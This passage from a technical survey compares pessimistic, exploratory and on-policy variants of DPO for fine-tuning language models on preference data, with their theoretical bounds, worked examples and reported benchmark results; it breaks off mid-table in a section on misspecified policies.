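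Huang and colleagues also extend the four-response example to two prompts and show that no choice of $\beta$ lets DPO match χPO there. A small $\beta$ risks a constant loss of reward, and a larger one leaves a gap of order $1/\log n$, while χPO's gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. At a million comparisons, $1/\log n$ is about 0.07 and $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.001, again ignoring constants. χPO's guarantee depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption. If judges can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, they prove that no method can succeed in general when the data are only guaranteed to cover a single good policy.

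#### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues compared the two losses on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The win rates are averages over three random seeds, with standard errors:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
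| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO is clearly more forgiving of a small $\beta$ or long training. It is not clearly better at its best, since the top results for the two methods are within a percentage point of each other. Comparing them at equal $\beta$ also favours χPO, because the same $\beta$ is a stronger penalty there. At $\beta = 0.05$ its win rate still fell by 8 points between the second and fourth epochs, so the developer would still need to decide when to stop. The experiment covers one small model and one task.

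### Adding a supervised term

A different correction keeps the DPO loss and adds ordinary supervised training on some baseline distribution of responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The baseline is usually the chosen responses in the data, and $\eta$ sets the term's weight. Practitioners had already used similar terms, as in ORPO. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derived this term from pessimism and called the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

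Their starting point is a game. An adversary chooses a reward function that fits the comparisons but makes the policy look as bad as possible next to the baseline. The developer chooses the policy that does best against this adversary:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\,\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$

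We now exchange the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward function, the best regularised value is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Writing the reward in terms of its optimal policy turns $\beta\log Z(x) - r(x,y)$ into $-\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. The $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ term is constant, which leaves the supervised term $-\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$.

Suppose again that the responses are A, B and C, and the data compare only A and B. DPO leaves the probability of C undetermined. Adding even a very small supervised term on the chosen responses drives that probability to zero, because C is never among them. The resulting policy is nearly optimal if C is a bad response but does badly if C is the best one. With the reference as the baseline, C would keep its probability of 0.20. Under the theory, though, the reference is a poor choice of baseline here, because the data must cover the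 baseline and they don't include C.

Liu and colleagues bound how far the reward of the game's solution can fall below that of any policy the data cover. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and is proportional to the square of that policy's coverage coefficient, introduced by Zhan and colleagues. The theorem sets $\beta$ to $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.002 for 260,000 comparisons, far below the values that developers normally use.

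#### The convexity condition

This guarantee is for the game with the maximum outside the minimum. It carries over to the RPO loss only if the maximum and minimum can be swapped, and the proof that they can requires the class of reward functions to satisfy a condition similar to convexity. In a convex class, the average of any two reward functions is also in the class. Linear reward functions form a convex class, but the functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally don't.

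Huang and colleagues use the four-response example again to show that the condition matters. The class contains two reward functions, one for each guess about which rare response is good. If neither rare response appears in the data, the two guesses have the same DPO loss and, by symmetry, the same supervised term, so no value of $\eta$ helps to choose between them. The fitted policy may then match the wrong guess and favour the worthless response as heavily as the DPO policy did.

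Adding the average of the two guesses to the class would solve the problem. Under the average, both rare responses have a reward of ½, the same as the safe one. With the supervised term, the fit selects this reward function, and the resulting policy gives the safe response 99.8% of the time at $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$. A large network could probably represent something close to that average. So the counterexample rules out a theorem that holds for every class, but it is weaker evidence that the term fails in real models. It also depends on the fit breaking a tie the wrong way, which would happen only half the time if ties were broken at random.

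Liu and colleagues note that $\beta$ only changes the size of DPO's update on each pair, whereas the supervised term changes its direction. The supervised term raises the probability of the chosen response even when widening the gap between the two responses alone would let both probabilities fall. They also note that some rich classes are convex, such as all reward functions below a fixed steepness. In experiments with two training setups for the Zephyr 7B chat models, RPO did better than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

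#### Related derivations

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) derive the same term differently in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. They fix the average reward of a "calibration" policy at zero, then penalise reward functions under which the best achievable value is high. Reversing the sign of the penalty makes the method optimistic instead of pessimistic, which is useful when the developer can collect new comparisons.

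Their offline theorem covers linear rewards and also gives a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, but its constant includes the distance between the average features of the fitted policy and those of the calibration policy. Barla and colleagues count it as an all-policy guarantee because training might produce any policy in the class. In simulations with 10 and 50 possible responses, averaged over 50 runs, the pessimistic method consistently had a smaller gap than plain maximum likelihood.

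Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, bring back explicit reward models. They use distillation, training the policy so that the differences between its implicit rewards match the differences between a reward model's scores. This gives each pair a finite target. Using several reward models also provides a way to measure uncertainty. The method has two stages, so it is less simple than DPO. Huang and colleagues place it in the same family as RPO and apply the same objection about convexity.

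### Combining several policies

χPO's guarantee requires the comparisons to come from the reference policy, and RPO's requires a known baseline that the data cover. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation) for public datasets such as UltraFeedback, where the distribution behind the responses is unknown. It measures uncertainty by how much several policies disagree.

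PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each, using small adapters on a shared model. At generation time, it scores each response by the lowest probability any policy gives it, then samples in proportion to these scores. Suppose one policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and another gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The lowest values are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.10. Dividing by their sum, 0.57, gives final probabilities of 0.32, 0.51 and 0.18. C ends up the least likely, despite having the highest probability under the first policy, because the second gives it only 0.10.

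Nobody can compute that sum over all possible responses to a real prompt, but rejection sampling avoids it. The program draws a response from one policy and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest score divided by that policy's probability. If it draws from the first policy in the example, it always accepts A and B and accepts C 19% of the time. It needs 1.8 draws on average to accept a response, and this number rises as the policies' probabilities differ more.

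The full method also multiplies each policy's probabilities by a correction for the arbitrary level of its implicit rewards. (The published acceptance rule leaves the proposing policy's correction out of the denominator, so the acceptance probability can exceed 1. Including it solves the problem.)

Each policy's own loss is slightly pessimistic too. It shifts the sigmoid so that a response that wins $w$ of $N$ comparisons counts as having won $w$ of $N + 2$. Three wins in 4 then count as 50%, and 300 wins in 400 count as 74.6%. In the experiments, Barla and colleagues treated the size of the shift as a tuning parameter and found that it made little difference.

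They prove that the regularised gap against any comparison policy is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{C_1 e^{R}\,|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|^2}{n}},\;\; \frac{C_\infty e^{R}\,|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|^2}{\beta n}\right\},$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses, and $C_1$ and $C_\infty$ are the comparison policy's average and worst-case ratios to the data distribution. The developer doesn't need to know either ratio. The bound also has the fast $1/n$ rate when $\beta$ is large.

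The proof assumes a tabular setting, which treats every response as unrelated to every other. With $10^{1000}$ possible responses, the bound is therefore meaningless, and the theorem would require more than 16,000 policies. Barla and colleagues used two or three. Using more made two of the models worse because each policy had less data to learn from. The proof is useful for understanding the idea behind PEPO, but it is little help in predicting how well PEPO performs on text.

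The experiments are more encouraging. The models trained on UltraFeedback, and the win rates are against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with each method at its best epoch:

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to be chance. However, these data violate the other methods' assumptions about where the responses come from, and the lead narrowed in a synthetic test where those assumptions held. The results also come from a faster version that combines the policies token by token, which the theorem doesn't cover. PEPO runs several policies to generate each response. Since its output is a sampling procedure and not a single network, it suits the last stage of training but not a stage that prepares a model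 for reinforcement learning.

### Doubting individual labels

Two more methods deal with unreliable labels. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to limit how confident a comparison can make the policy. Conformal prediction turns a predictor's outputs into sets of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate.

The method first fits an ordinary DPO policy on part of the labelled data. It then measures how often the policy's predictions fail on the rest and sets a threshold so that the prediction set for a new pair contains the true label with probability at least $1-\gamma$. If the set contains a single label, the method assumes that the corresponding response wins with probability at least $1 - \gamma/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate allowed for this inference about win rates. If the set contains both labels or neither, the method allows any win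 rate. The final policy is trained on new, unlabelled pairs to minimise the loss under the worst allowed win rate for each pair.

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.06$, the best prediction is a win rate of 80% for a pair with a single label and 50% for any other pair. This stops the implicit reward gap from growing without limit, but it introduces a bias, because C truly beats A 88% of the time and no amount of unlabelled data will move the target above 80%.

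The theory assumes that the preference model is correct and that the labelled and future pairs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The bound on the regularised gap then has an estimation error that shrinks like $1/n$ in the number of unlabelled pairs, plus terms for the limits of the policy class and the width of the uncertainty sets. A matching lower bound shows that the bias from those sets can persist, and the gap levelled off above zero in simulations. The bound's coverage coefficient involves responses from every policy in the class, so the method, though pessimistic, has no single-policy guarantee and does little about responses missing from the data.

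The main language-model experiment used Qwen3 8B and rankings of six responses. Compared with DPO, the method reduced the average size of the prediction sets by 2.8%, and it ordered 66.6% of pairs correctly against DPO's 66.5%. Smaller sets mean more specific predictions of how judges will rank responses, which is only indirect evidence that the policy writes better ones. If the data were pairs, this experiment's settings, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, would make the objective favour a 50% win rate for every pair, and the policy would learn nothing.

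Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, address labels that are wrong or deliberately randomised. They keep χPO's link function and clip but replace the log loss with the squared difference between the predicted win probability and the label. The squared difference never exceeds 1, so a single bad label can do only limited damage. If the model prefers the wrong response by an implicit reward gap of 5, the pair pulls about twice as hard as an undecided pair under the log loss, but only 5% as hard under the squared loss. (The drawback is that the model is equally slow to correct its own confident mistakes.)

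Randomising labels protects the annotators' privacy. In one standard scheme, each annotator's true label survives with probability 73% and flips otherwise, so nobody can be sure what a given person chose. Coding labels as +1 and −1, the flips shrink the average label by a factor $c$, which is 2.16 here. Square χPO multiplies the noisy labels by $c$ to undo this. If a share $\rho$ of the labels is also corrupt, its gap in reward is, up to constants,

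$$e^{2R}\,\frac{V}{R}\,\sqrt{C_1(\pi)}\left(c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\rho}\right)$$

when the corruption happens before the randomisation. When it happens afterwards, $\sqrt{c\rho}$ replaces $\sqrt{\rho}$, because multiplying by $c$ now amplifies the corrupt labels as well. With 1% corrupt labels, the terms are 0.10 and 0.15. More data does not reduce either one. These are upper bounds, so they suggest that the order matters but don't prove it.

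A stricter version also protects the prompts and responses, but it requires sampling from a distribution over all policies in the class, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge is computationally impractical. They offer this version as a theoretical benchmark. Their experiments are only a proof of concept.

### Choosing between the methods

If the developer generated the comparisons from the reference policy, χPO has the strongest theory. For public data from unknown models, PEPO has better experimental support, and a supervised term on the chosen responses is the easiest to try. Barla and colleagues list as an open problem finding a DPO-like method that has single-policy guarantees for general policy classes when the data distribution is unknown.

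| Method | Change to the loss | Coverage needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | Adds the probability ratio to its logarithm and clips the difference | One comparison policy | Responses come from the reference |
| RPO | Adds supervised training on baseline responses | One comparison policy and the baseline | Convex class of reward functions |
| PEPO | Shifts the sigmoid; combines several policies by their lowest probability | One comparison policy | Finite table of unrelated prompts and responses |
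| LatentCP-DPO | Trains on worst-case win rates instead of labels | Every policy in the class | Correct preference model and exchangeable data |
| Square χPO | Uses χPO's link with a squared error on win probabilities | One comparison policy | As for χPO, with few corrupt labels |

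## Collecting new comparisons during training

A pessimistic loss keeps the policy away from responses that the data hardly cover, but finding out whether any of those responses are good requires new labels. If a judge is available during training, the developer can sample responses from the policy as it changes and have the judge compare them.

### The iterative procedure

Training starts with the reference policy as the current policy and repeats these steps:

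1. Draw two responses to each prompt in a batch from the current policy.
2. Have a judge (a person, a reward model or another language model) pick the better response in each pair.
3. Add the pairs to the data and refit the policy with the trajectory loss.

Drawing responses from the policy being trained is called on-policy sampling. The procedure is usually called iterative DPO when it uses a few large batches, and online DPO when it updates the policy after every pair or small batch.

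The reference policy in the loss should normally stay fixed. Some versions replace it each round with the latest policy, which changes the objective. In the running example at $\beta = 1$, a perfect first fit gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. If that policy becomes the new reference, a perfect second fit gives 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, which is the optimum for $\beta = 0.5$. After $K$ rounds the effective penalty is $\beta/K$, so the policy moves towards always answering C. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* makes this criticism of REBEL, a related method that fits differences in a reward model's scores. In its experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, REBEL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrects for the moving reference was still improving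 and had reached 44.1%. These differences are small but in the predicted direction.

### An early account

Xiong and colleagues gave one of the first theoretical treatments of iterative DPO. In their scheme, the two responses in a pair can come from different policies. The main policy is the best fit to all the data so far, and the developer will deploy it. The developer chooses the other policy only to make the comparisons informative, so its responses need not be good.

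If the existing data cover the contrast between the optimal policy and the reference, the second response can come from the reference. Otherwise, the second policy should be the one whose reward relative to the main policy is most uncertain, within a limit on the KL divergence between them. For rewards that are linear in $d$ known features, choosing it this way reaches a gap of $\epsilon$ even if the starting data cover nothing. It takes about $d\log d$ rounds and, up to logarithmic factors, $S^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, where $S$ is the reciprocal of the sigmoid's smallest slope over the allowed rewards. If the rewards reach 5, $S$ is about 150.

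In the main experiment, a 13-billion-parameter reward model was used in place of human judges. Offline DPO trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 77,000 labelled pairs. Iterative DPO started from 25,000 of those pairs and collected another 52,000 over three rounds, so both methods used the same number of labels. On test prompts, the reward model's average score was 0.27 for the supervised baseline, 2.15 for offline DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. The same reward model supplied both the labels and the scores, so the comparison judged by GPT-4 is more convincing. On 100 prompts, the iterative model beat the offline model 42 times, lost 13 times and tied 45 times.

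Length explains some of the progress between rounds, since the average response grew from 161 tokens after the first round to 263 after the third. It explains less of the lead over offline DPO, whose responses averaged 241 tokens.

### When sampling from the current policy is enough

Suppose A and C are the only responses, C's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta = 0.25$. The reference policy gives C 1.8% of the time, and the optimal policy gives it half the time. Among 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference, only about 35 contain both responses, and the rest give no information about which response is better. With so few useful pairs, an error of one standard error would move the fitted policy's probability of C from 50% to either 18% or 82%.

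But at either end of that range, about 295 of the next 1,000 pairs contain both responses. A second fit narrows the range to between 37% and 63%. Getting 295 such pairs from the reference policy would take more than 8,000 samples.

*Coverage Improvement* turns this into a theorem for policies of the form $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$, where $\phi$ is a list of known features. Its coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the variance of any combination of features under the optimal policy exceeds the variance under the sampling policy. In the example, this falls from 14 for the reference to at most 1.7 after a typical first round. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coefficient for any policy whose parameters lie within a distance $r$ of the optimal ones. If round $k$ samples from a policy within a distance $r_k$, then with high probability the next policy satisfies

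$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\le\; \text{constant}\times\frac{C(r_k)\log n}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs per round. A smaller distance means better coverage, and better coverage means a smaller distance after the next fit.

The first batch needs at least on the order of $C(R)$ pairs for this to start, if the parameters can be as far as $R$ from the optimum. In the example with A and C, a first batch of 50 pairs has a one in six chance of containing no useful comparison. If the batch is above the threshold size, the distance to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor of order $R/\sqrt n$. This floor no longer depends on how well the reference covered the optimal policy.

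On-policy DPO can need far fewer comparisons than offline learning. With $C(R) = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and a target distance of 0.1, offline learning needs on the order of $C(R)/0.1^2$ comparisons, or a million, while on-policy DPO needs about 50,000, in five rounds of 10,000. These figures leave out the theorem's constants, which multiply the batch size by at least 280,000 with ten features and $\beta = 1/R$. The result therefore describes how the number of comparisons scales, but a developer cannot use it to decide how many to collect. It also assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that every feature direction varies under the optimal policy.

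If $C(r)$ grows fast enough with distance, the middle batches can be much smaller than the first and last. The first should be large because coverage is poor, and the last because precision requires many labels.

The paper also proposes a method that doesn't depend on the reference's coverage. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen before training so that the compared responses differ in every feature direction. Two rounds and about $dR^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons are then enough. However, computing that distribution requires optimising over all possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for text.

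The experimental results are in the direction the theory predicts. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on-policy improved quickly over five rounds, averaged over five runs, while offline DPO levelled off early and then got worse. But the on-policy model had about five times as many labels, because it received new ones each round while the offline model made five passes over the first round's pairs. The experiment by Xiong and colleagues used equal budgets, so it is better evidence of what on-policy sampling itself contributes.

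In the chat experiment, the starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 32.0%, and three epochs of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%. The on-policy model reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its three rounds, so it overtook the offline model in the second round.

### When the model supplies its own labels

If no judge is available, the model can grade its own responses. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a simple version in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy. In each round, the algorithm samples pairs from the current policy, uses that policy as the new reference, and fits the implicit reward differences to the differences in log-probability with a squared loss.

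With a perfect fit, each round raises every probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales, which means squaring when $\beta = 1$. In the running example, the probabilities of A, B and C go from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round, and to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two. The policy puts more probability on A each round, although A is the worst response, and its regularised sub-optimality rises from 0.33 towards 1.72.

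The guarantees therefore concern confidence and consistency, not quality. Fu and colleagues define a policy's condition number as the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely response. In the example it starts at 2 and falls towards 1. For one round with $n$ samples, they construct a hard case in which any algorithm leaves the top response with a probability of at most one half on a share of prompts of order

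$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the initial condition number. Over several rounds, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the influence of the starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds.

These results assume that the policy class contains the optimum for each round's objective. They also assume that the most likely response has at least some minimum probability and exceeds the second most likely response's probability by a fixed margin, on every prompt and in every round. This second assumption is demanding for long text. If each token on the most likely path has a probability of 0.9, a 200-token response has a probability of about $7\times10^{-10}$, and the condition number is about 1.4 billion.

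Self-rewarding can still help when the most likely answer is usually correct, as it may be for a model that already does well at arithmetic. The theorems do not cover the original version by Yuan and colleagues (2024), in which the model judges its own responses explicitly and may draw on knowledge that the log-probability doesn't reflect.

### When sampling from the current policy fails

On-policy sampling can only improve coverage of responses that the policy produces at least occasionally. Xie and colleagues show that this limitation can be severe, using an example with two responses. The good response has reward 1, the ordinary one has reward ½, and the reference policy gives the good one a probability of only $\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$.

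Online DPO first samples a pair from the reference. With probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$, both responses are the ordinary one. Such a pair has a loss of $\log 2$ under every policy, so the gradient is zero and the policy stays at the reference for the next round. The chance that this continues for $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds is about 37%. While the policy stays at the reference, the regularised gap is at least $1/8$, because the optimal value is at least $1 - \beta\log(1/\varepsilon) = 7/8$ and the reference's value is at most $3/4$.

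| $\beta$ | Reference probability of the good response | Rounds without progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | about 260 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | about 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.000000001% | about 36 billion |

Each round here is a single pair. A delay of 260 pairs is a minor problem, but a delay of 134,000 could use up a whole labelling budget. The proposition covers only values of $\beta$ below about 0.087, so it does not apply at DPO's usual 0.1. It also does not conflict with the result on coverage improvement, because that result requires a first batch at least about as large as the coverage coefficient.

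### Exploratory preference optimisation

The remedy that Xie and colleagues propose, XPO, adds one term to the loss. Each pair now has one response from the current policy and one, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference. After $t$ rounds, the new policy minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

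The second sum is the DPO loss. The first gets smaller as the policy gives less probability to samples from the reference policy. It is RPO's supervised term with the sign reversed and the reference policy as the baseline, so it produces optimism rather than pessimism.

The telescoping identity explains why. For the optimal policy, the value of a prompt equals $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ for every response $y$, so for a given reward, a lower probability for $y$ implies a higher value for the prompt. A policy that fits the comparisons but makes ordinary responses unlikely therefore implies that a much better response exists. Among policies that fit about equally well, the added term selects the one that implies the highest value. The next samples test whether the untried response is in fact better. If it is good, it keeps its probability, and if it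 is bad, it loses its comparisons and the DPO loss lowers its probability again.

In the two-response problem, suppose the class contains only the reference and the optimal policy. After a pair of ordinary responses, both policies have the same DPO loss. The added term then favours the optimal policy because, at $\beta = 0.02$, that policy gives the ordinary response a probability below $10^{-8}$. The next pair therefore almost certainly compares the good response with the ordinary one.

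#### The guarantee

The proof starts from an exact decomposition of the gap. For any policy $\pi$ with implicit reward $\hat r$,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi - \log\pi^*_\beta\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r - r].$$

For the earlier fitted policy, with probabilities 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, the first term is 0.143 and the other two add up to −0.124, so the gap is 0.019, as before.

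XPO's added term keeps the first average small. The rest is the error in the implicit reward difference between a response from $\pi$ and one from the reference. XPO labels exactly this kind of pair, except that the labelled responses come from earlier policies. The proof therefore needs a limit on how often a new policy can produce responses that its predecessors rarely did. The limit is the coverability coefficient,

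$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

written here for a single prompt. It measures how well the best possible data distribution $\mu$ would cover the class, whereas global coverage uses the reference. For one prompt, it equals the sum, over responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each one. With two responses, it is at most 2, however rare the good one is under the reference.

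If the class contains the optimal policy, total rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and no implicit reward exceeds $V$ in size, then with high probability the best policy from $T$ rounds satisfies, up to a constant,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

The factor $e^{1/(8\beta)}$ is gone, so $\beta$ can be small. But coverability is small only if the policy class is restricted. A class of 1,000 policies has a coverability of at most 1,000, while a class that can concentrate on any of $10^{1000}$ responses has a coverability of $10^{1000}$. Nobody knows where the class of policies that a network can reach in fine-tuning falls between these extremes.

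The added term makes the loss non-convex even for policies that are linear in known features. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks, and exploration matters most when $\beta$ is small. The right $\alpha$ depends on the coverability, which is unknown. The proof requires deterministic transitions.

#### The experiment

Xie and colleagues trained a supervised version of Llama 3 8B for three rounds, using a preference model as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are length-controlled win rates. Arena-Hard is another automated test of chat quality.

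| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

XPO leads by about 2 points on the chat tests, but Xie and colleagues warn that results can differ by 3 or 4 points between random seeds. The implementation also departs from the theory by sampling both responses from the current policy and using a tiny $\alpha$ in the first two rounds and zero in the third. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the lower bound does not apply, so there was less reason to expect plain sampling to fail. The results show that the added term does no obvious harm to a real model, but they hardly test whether it finds responses that plain sampling would miss.

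### Choosing the second response

Xie and colleagues report that drawing both responses from the current policy can fail at small $\beta$ even when the reference covers everything well. One reason is that a policy giving one answer 99.9% of the time produces identical pairs 99.8% of the time, and these carry no information. Pairing the policy's response with one from the reference avoids this problem. But later in training, the policy's responses may be so much better than the reference's that they win nearly every comparison, which also gives little information. XPO's guarantee holds for any fixed source of second responses, and a variant draws them from a mixture of all the policies so far.

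Developers have mostly used simpler methods, which Xiong and colleagues list. Anthropic paired models from different points in training, and Meta varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2. Another option is to draw $n$ responses and use the one that a reward model scores highest. This keeps the KL divergence from the current policy to at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 for eight responses.

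Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, separates exploration from the choice of the main policy more completely. In each round of the method, PbPO, an exploring policy maximises the uncertainty in the feature difference between its responses and those of the previous main policy. A judge labels one pair from the two. The new main policy then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\big\{J(\pi,r) - J(\pi_{\text{prev}},r)\big\},$$

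where $J(\pi, r)$ is the policy's expected reward under $r$, and $\mathcal{R}$ contains every reward function that explains the labels nearly as well as the best one. Jia describes this step as partly exploration, but it is pessimistic, like the offline method of Zhan and colleagues. The exploring policy is what brings in new information.

Jia bounds the regret, which is the total shortfall in expected reward over $K$ rounds, for rewards that are linear in $d$ features:

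| Reward model | Upper bound for PbPO | Lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole response | $S\,d\sqrt K$ | $d\sqrt K$ |
| A score for each of $H$ tokens | $S\,d\,H^{3/2}\sqrt K$ | $d\,H\sqrt K$ |

The upper bounds omit logarithmic factors. Finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best takes about $S^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons for whole-response scores, the same order as in the theorem by Xiong and colleagues. Token scores multiply this by $H^3$, which is 8 million for a 200-token response, because the model has separate weights for every position and each comparison gives information only about a difference in totals. The bound could be even larger, because $S$ grows exponentially with the range of total rewards. If that range grows with response length, the bound is too large to be useful for long text.

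The practical version replaces $\mathcal{R}$ with a penalty and trains a reward model against the policy, so it no longer has the single loss that made DPO attractive. Jia reports that this version consistently outperformed other preference methods on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy on these benchmarks is only indirect evidence that a policy is close to optimal for the judge's preferences.

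### Whether new labels are worth their cost

The gain depends on how poorly the existing data cover the optimal policy. In the earlier example with $R = 10$, on-policy DPO had a large advantage when the coverage coefficient was 10,000. It has no proven advantage when the coefficient is below 100, because its theorem always requires at least on the order of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons.

Human labels are also slow to collect. Xiong and colleagues say that Anthropic and Meta gathered them in roughly weekly rounds, and Llama 2 used about 1.4 million new comparisons on top of 1.5 million existing ones. All the language-model experiments described here except Jia's used a reward or preference model as the judge. Once the developer has trained or obtained such a model, labeling takes little more than computing time, but the policy learns the model's preferences, including its mistakes.

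Much of the benefit may not require new human labels. In the experiment with equal budgets, Xiong and colleagues also trained a reward model on the original 77,000 labels and used it to label fresh responses over several rounds. The resulting policy scored 2.59, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO with new labels, so it achieved about 85% of the improvement that new labels gave. They regard this method as a second choice because a reward model trained on old responses becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them.

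A developer can therefore start with generated labels and reserve human labels for responses with high log-ratios to the reference, where generated and human labels are most likely to differ. The developer can also use the few hundred fresh comparisons collected to check a fitted policy in the next refit, but will then need new ones for the next check.

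## When the policy cannot express the reward

The bounds so far assume realisability, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters gives the optimal regularised policy. No real language model satisfies this exactly. Even billions of parameters are few compared with the $10^{1000}$ possible 200-token responses, so the model can't represent the optimal policy for most reward functions. Training only a small adapter or the last few layers narrows the set of policies available further. More comparisons help identify which of these policies minimises the loss, but they can't remove the error that comes from the optimal policy not being among them.

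### The loss as a weighted projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out which policy that is. Suppose a prompt's data contain $n(y,y')$ comparisons of each pair of responses, and $y$ truly wins with probability $p(y \succ y')$. The policy with the lowest expected loss minimises

$$\sum_{y,y'} n(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(y\succ y')\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y)-\hat r_\theta(y')\big)\Big).$$

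This is the total excess loss over all the comparisons. Minimizing it projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express, with each pair weighted by how often judges compared it. If the true reward is in the set, every term can be zero at once and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, fitting some pairs better means fitting others worse, and the best fit depends on the weights.

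Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The gaps between the rewards match those in the running example, so we can call the responses A, B and C. The reference gives each response a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $1$, $e^{\theta}$ and $e^{-\theta}$. A positive $\theta$ favours B and a negative one favours C, but no value makes both more likely than A. The comparisons of B with A therefore pull $\theta$ up, while those of C with A and C with B pull it down.

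Now suppose the data contain 50 comparisons of A with B for every 5 of each of the other pairs. The table shows the results at $\beta = 1$, with every win rate exactly right.

| Policy | $\theta$ | A, B, C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
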